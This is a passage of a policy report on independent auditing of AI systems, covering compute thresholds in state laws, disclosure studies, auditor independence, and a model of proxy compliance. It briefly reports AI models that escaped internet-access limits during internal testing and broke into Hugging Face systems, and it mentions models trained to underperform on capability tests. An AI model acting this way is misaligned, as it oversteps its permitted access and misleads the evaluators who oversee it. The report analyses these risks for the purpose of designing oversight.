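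A model trained with fewer operations than the threshold is not a "frontier model" under these laws. Its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it, and the framework that an Illinois auditor checks would not have to cover it. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above the threshold. A large developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would need neither the framework nor the audit, however capable those models were.

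Better training methods could make this more common. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to reach in 2026, and the number halves every year. In 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, a developer could reach the same level with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. The law would no longer cover a model with that ability, even though it would be just as dangerous.

The threshold does have advantages. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it knows which rules will apply. A threshold based on ability would require a test, and companies could argue about the test or train a model to do badly on it.

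Legislators could lower the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the Commission add models below that threshold. If Illinois lowered its threshold, its revenue requirement would still protect small companies from the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues use performance instead of operations in their definition, which covers models no more than a year behind the best. This approach would follow the technology better, but somebody would have to decide each year which models qualified.

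California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, and the Illinois agency will recommend any changes in annual reports starting in 2029. Since the first Illinois report is due a year after audits begin, the Illinois legislature may want to change the threshold sooner.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The federal government would license and oversee verification organisations that large developers would hire as auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has also passed a law directing officials to study such a system.

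Trahan then co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian agency. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security establishment.

By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The June draft would require auditors to have a federal licence, which Illinois does not require. Developers would still hire the auditors, who could therefore worry about losing clients.

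A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit in practice. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own rules, but only if that regime includes outside audits at least as strict as its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar provisions without this condition. The White House accord would not qualify because it does not require audits.

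## What critics say is still missing

New York's audits cover race and sex, and the Illinois audits will cover catastrophes. Neither covers pollution, privacy or the pay of the workers who label training data. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out how much of this anyone examines without being legally required to, and whether doing so changes anything.

### Harms that developers leave out

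Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a general-purpose model. They compared these with 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public rankings, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- offensive or culturally sensitive content
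- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

The researchers scored how fully each source covered each subject. A source received 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", and 2 for a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named test. It received 3 if it also described the method well enough for readers to interpret the result.

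Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject and, apart from public rankings, kept only peer-reviewed ones. But they counted every developer's report, even when it ignored a subject. A badly designed test can also earn a 3, because the scores measure how fully a test was described.

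Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, and one interviewee explained that companies see offensive output as a risk to their reputation. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered these either. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, of which there were only four, to 0.18 for the 11 released three years later. Meta described its bias tests in detail for early models, including Llama 1 and 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one.

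Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit groups that develop models. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that the company played down bias in the current political climate, and that such tests often ran only if they would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

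One reply, that outsiders and developers can share the work, holds for only some subjects. Outsiders already study bias thoroughly, and readers have more reason to trust them on it. But they cannot work out how much electricity a company used in training, or interview labellers whose employer and country are secret. They also concentrate on the most popular models, so less popular ones may get no scrutiny. Another reply, that nobody has reliable methods for some of these subjects, is partly true of privacy and working conditions. But companies used to report environmental costs in some detail, so a lack of methods can't explain why they stopped.

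These scores probably understate the gap. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on inequality, employment and public trust, because these depend on how people use a model after its release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly says that AI testing in general focuses on what text models can do and pays less attention to their effects on the people and institutions that use them.

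A second measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers companies' openness about their whole business. It checked whether 13 developers disclosed each of 100 kinds of information. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has.

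Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. The researchers revised the 100 questions, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, but these companies were answering different questions. Individual cases give clearer evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

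IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before buying than users of a free chatbot do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

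### Consultation without power

When developers examine a system's effects, they often decide for themselves who might be harmed and how. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues argued that inviting people to take part does not solve this problem by itself. Millions of people already take part in AI by labelling images or correcting a program's mistakes, often without pay or credit. Companies and governments also consult people in short projects, then decide what to do with the answers. Sloane and colleagues contrasted both with participation as justice, a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power over the design. They warned that organisations could use consultation to make a system look more legitimate than it is.

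Amsterdam's consultation on Smart Check fits this description fairly well, since the city asked welfare recipients late and went ahead against their advice.

Outside auditors can also leave out the people a system affects. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies of or about audits, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that researchers often tested systems without involving those people. Studies of a system's wider setting were the most likely to include them. For instance, one group of researchers held workshops with families and front-line staff to examine child welfare algorithms. But only 15 of the 341 studies were of this kind, and just six of those mentioned interviews, workshops or similar methods in their summaries, though some of the other nine may have used them too.

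There are good reasons not to give every consulted group a veto. The people affected may disagree with each other, and whoever speaks for them may not be typical. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't identify everyone it might affect. In a city, elected politicians have a better claim to make the final decision than an advisory council does. But these reasons don't explain why Amsterdam waited two years to ask, since it is easiest to decide whether to build a system before anyone has built it.

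### Who chooses the auditor

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tried to map the field of AI auditing. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no common definition of an audit and no widely used standards, so outsiders could rarely verify what a company meant when it said its product had been audited. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for the people most at risk of harm, and possibly accreditation for auditors.

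Many of the people surveyed would gain business from compulsory audits, so their support for them calls for some caution. The lack of agreed meanings is easier to confirm, and it makes audit washing possible. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes audit washing as powerful interests using audits to create an impression of accountability without supporting actual accountability. The hiring software vendor in New York could say its audit had ensured freedom from "any biases" partly because so little was required to call something an "audit".

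*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* traces the problem to control over information. Frontier companies hold the data, logs and models that a serious assessment requires, so they can largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Researchers can test released models without permission, and government institutes test some models before release, although the companies usually decide how much those institutes may see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have selected.

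The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors and provide funding. Auditors paid by such a body would have less reason to fear losing a client over an unfavourable report.

A related idea is to turn AI auditing into a profession. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) discusses how it might become one and gives policymakers seven recommendations. Groves had earlier led the interviews with New York's auditors, some of whom worked with data they knew to be poor. A professional body could set minimum data standards and expel members who ignored them.

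EU platform audits suggest that professional standards are not enough as long as companies choose and pay their own auditors. EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong to one of the most regulated professions, yet they gave no verdict on many of the platforms' most important obligations.

### Why querying a model is not enough

Even independent auditors may not have enough access to the models they audit. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only question a model will miss faults that better access would reveal. An auditor might ask a chatbot a thousand questions about making weapons and be refused every time, but this doesn't show that no other wording would get an answer. With access to the model's parameters, the auditor could use mathematical methods to search for such wording.

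Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documents and the results of internal tests. Without it, an auditor may misread a good result. For example, a model can score 95 per cent on a fairness test because its training data contained the questions and answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

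Some risks arise before outsiders can test a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testing the finished product could not have prevented this. The paper recommends that independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

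METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems in March 2026. These pilots give outsiders much better access than most earlier tests did, but outsiders still need an invitation, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to invite them.

### The case for assessment by insiders

Companies can make a serious case for doing much of the assessment themselves, since their engineers know the system best and can test it throughout development. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes outside assessors as a complement to internal teams. These assessors can check whether a company ran its tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions, which takes less time than repeating all the work. But the forum would let developers choose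 when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look.

Many respondents to a US government consultation also valued internal assessment. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a federal agency for telecommunications policy, reports that they thought internal assessment identifies risks, builds expertise within the organisation and gives independent evaluators something to verify. NTIA added that the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation too. Doing the internal assessment first is sensible, provided that the company shows the independent evaluators its results.

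Companies also worry about trade secrets and the theft of their models. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards. For instance, an auditor could run tests on the model's parameters without being able to download them, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Embedded assessments already use the second arrangement, which suggests that secrecy is a reason to control auditors' access more than to refuse it.

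Standards for AI assessment are still immature, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as one that appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

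The lack of settled standards is a strong argument against hurried laws but a weaker one for self-assessment, because a company's own engineers lack those standards too and have an interest in choosing the easier test. Outsiders can do useful work before scientists agree on every measurement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype with a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, interview questions to find out whether they did their jobs, and a scale for judging both the process and the results. An assessor could use it to discover that nobody had been responsible for testing a system after launch, even without knowing which test was right. The prototype has had only early trials, so it isn't yet clear whether two assessors using it would reach the same judgement.

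### What happens after an audit

Better audits would achieve little if companies could ignore them. Birhane and colleagues looked for signs that audits had led to consequences, both in academic research and outside it. For the academic part, they read through the proceedings of several computing conferences and searched two larger collections by keyword. Outside universities, they examined examples from journalism, campaign groups, governments, companies, law firms and consultancies. They counted an evaluation as an audit only if:

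- it examined a specific system or dataset
- the people doing it worked separately from those who had built the system
- it compared the system with some stated or implied expectation
- it aimed to help hold somebody accountable

The researchers used a generous definition of impact that included press coverage of a neglected harm. Even so, they concluded that only some audits led to the accountability their creators wanted. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and few included a demand for a particular change. Among studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5 per cent of the summaries mentioned bias but only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

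Some audits and legal challenges did lead to change. *Gender Shades* led to better products, and the creators of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset withdrew it after an audit. Foxglove, a British non-profit legal group, helped overturn an algorithm that set school exam grades and stop another that sorted visa applications. Regulators can impose penalties directly, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office did when it fined TikTok over its use of children's data. The effects of consultancies' work were mostly unclear, partly because clients often keep the results confidential.

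These examples don't give a success rate. Birhane and colleagues selected well-documented cases outside universities, so campaigners and regulators may fail more often than the examples suggest. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and the newest studies in the sample were from 2022.

The cases do suggest what makes an audit effective. The academic audits with the most visible effects named the company publicly and reached journalists, campaigners or regulators. Foxglove worked on behalf of people with a specific complaint and could take it to court. *Can AI be Accountable?* concludes that auditors should state the problem they are addressing and the outcome they want before choosing a method. In Bovens's terms, they need to know which forum will receive the audit and what that forum can do.

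In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. They judged that 179 findings described a significant risk in an identifiable company's models. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard that it attributed to the finding.

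Some companies may have fixed a fault quietly, or fixed it publicly without saying who found it. The 86 per cent is therefore better read as the share of cases in which outsiders can't tell whether the company acted, which is still a serious problem because customers and regulators need to know. In a wider group of 211 findings, governments and other policymakers took up 40, but only one case involved binding action.

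Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures, like those in food safety, aviation and finance, for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the repairs. Europe's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to respond to their auditors, but the Illinois law does not require this of AI developers.

### Why a company might stop at the paperwork

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why visible compliance does not always mean real safety. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a customer, such as a hospital, which then finds switching vendors expensive. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence of harm. The table lists the main variables and their values in a worked example.

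| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | Probability of harm if the vendor does nothing | 0.6 |
| *e* | Mitigation: how far the vendor lowers that probability | Vendor chooses |
| *t* | Auditability: how easy the vendor makes it to check the system | Vendor chooses, but customers require at least 0.2 |
| *m* | Monitoring by the customer | Customer chooses |
| *s* | Cost of switching to another vendor | 9 or 1 |
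| *p* | Chance of usable evidence from auditability and monitoring | 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*) |
| Δ | Extra exposure to penalties from independent audits | 0 or 1 |
| λ*F* | Size of the penalty, where 1 equals the cost of the harm to society | 1 |
| *k* | How steeply the cost of mitigation rises | 1 |

The vendor sets auditability at 0.2, the minimum it needs to make the sale. Anything more would cost money and help the regulator collect evidence against it.

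Suppose at first that the customer does no monitoring and there are no independent audits. The chance of usable evidence is then 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18. Each further reduction in risk costs the vendor more than the last, and the cost of the next small step is *k* × *e*. The step also lowers the penalties the vendor can expect to pay, by λ*F* × (*p* + Δ). Real mitigation therefore pays only while

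*k* × *e* < λ*F* × (*p* + Δ)

With the example's numbers, the vendor stops when *e* reaches 0.18 because it expects to pay for only 18 per cent of the damage. This leaves a 0.42 probability of harm. Society would be better off if the vendor continued to 0.6, because even the last and most expensive step costs less than the harm it prevents. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", meaning that the vendor fully meets the visible requirement but does too little about the harm.

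Customer monitoring helps somewhat because it makes evidence more likely and gives the vendor another reason to reduce harm, since a customer who expects less harm will monitor less. The full condition includes both effects by replacing *p* with 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*) / (1 + *m*) in the example. But customers monitor less when switching is expensive, because evidence is of little use to them if they cannot afford to leave.

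| Setting | *s* | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Cheaper to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Cheaper to switch, strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the vendor has an exposure of 0.18 without any monitoring, and audits add the 0.42 needed to reach 0.60, however expensive it is to switch. Larger penalties could have the same effect. If the penalty were about 3.3 times the cost of the harm, exposure would also reach about 0.6 (3.3 × 0.18), and the vendor would remove the risk without an independent audit. Compulsory incident reports and liability for actual harm would also add to the right-hand side of the condition.

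The model is a simplification, and Burnat and Davidson present the numbers as an illustration. It has only one vendor, which doesn't worry about its long-term reputation, and real companies can rarely reduce a risk to zero. Burnat and Davidson also note that a ceremonial audit, or one by an auditor the vendor has captured, adds very little to Δ. New York's audits would probably add little too, because they come with no right of access and no penalty for a bad result.

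Researchers could test some of the model's predictions. If the model is right, giving outsiders better access should narrow the gap between the results companies report and the results outsiders measure. Companies whose customers can't easily leave should also produce as much documentation as other companies but do less to prevent harm.

### Audits instead of limits

The AI Now Institute disputes the model's assumption that a strong enough audit is the solution, although it had itself proposed impact assessments for public agencies in 2018. By 2023 it was arguing that governments had come to rely too much on audits, impact assessments and access to data. Large technology companies had built their own auditing tools and could treat the procedures as a routine business expense. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that it was too early for prescriptive rules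 and that his organisation supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's.

AI Now's deeper objection is that auditors usually check how well a system performs its task but take the company's business model for granted. It cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who argue that this keeps people from asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had asked much the same question about Smart Check. AI Now also fears that effort put into audits leaves less for outright limits on what companies may do.

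One critique is more favorable to inspections in which a regulator looks for a particular breach of the law, as Australia's competition authority did when it examined the algorithms of the hotel comparison website Trivago. The regulator knows what would count as a violation, whereas someone auditing a social network for harm to society has no comparable standard. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first AI auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too widespread and varied.

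The claim that audits displace legal limits is hard to prove because nobody knows what legislators would have done otherwise. American hiring laws offer some evidence against the claim. Colorado and Connecticut did not adopt New York's requirement for an outside audit, but they didn't ban hiring software either, so audits were probably not the main obstacle to a ban. Governments can also use both, as the EU's AI Act does by prohibiting some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requiring assessments for others.

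Audits can help people who want limits on AI, as *Gender Shades* helped campaigners against police use of face recognition. Somebody also has to check that a limit is being kept, and nobody outside Google had the power to check its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.
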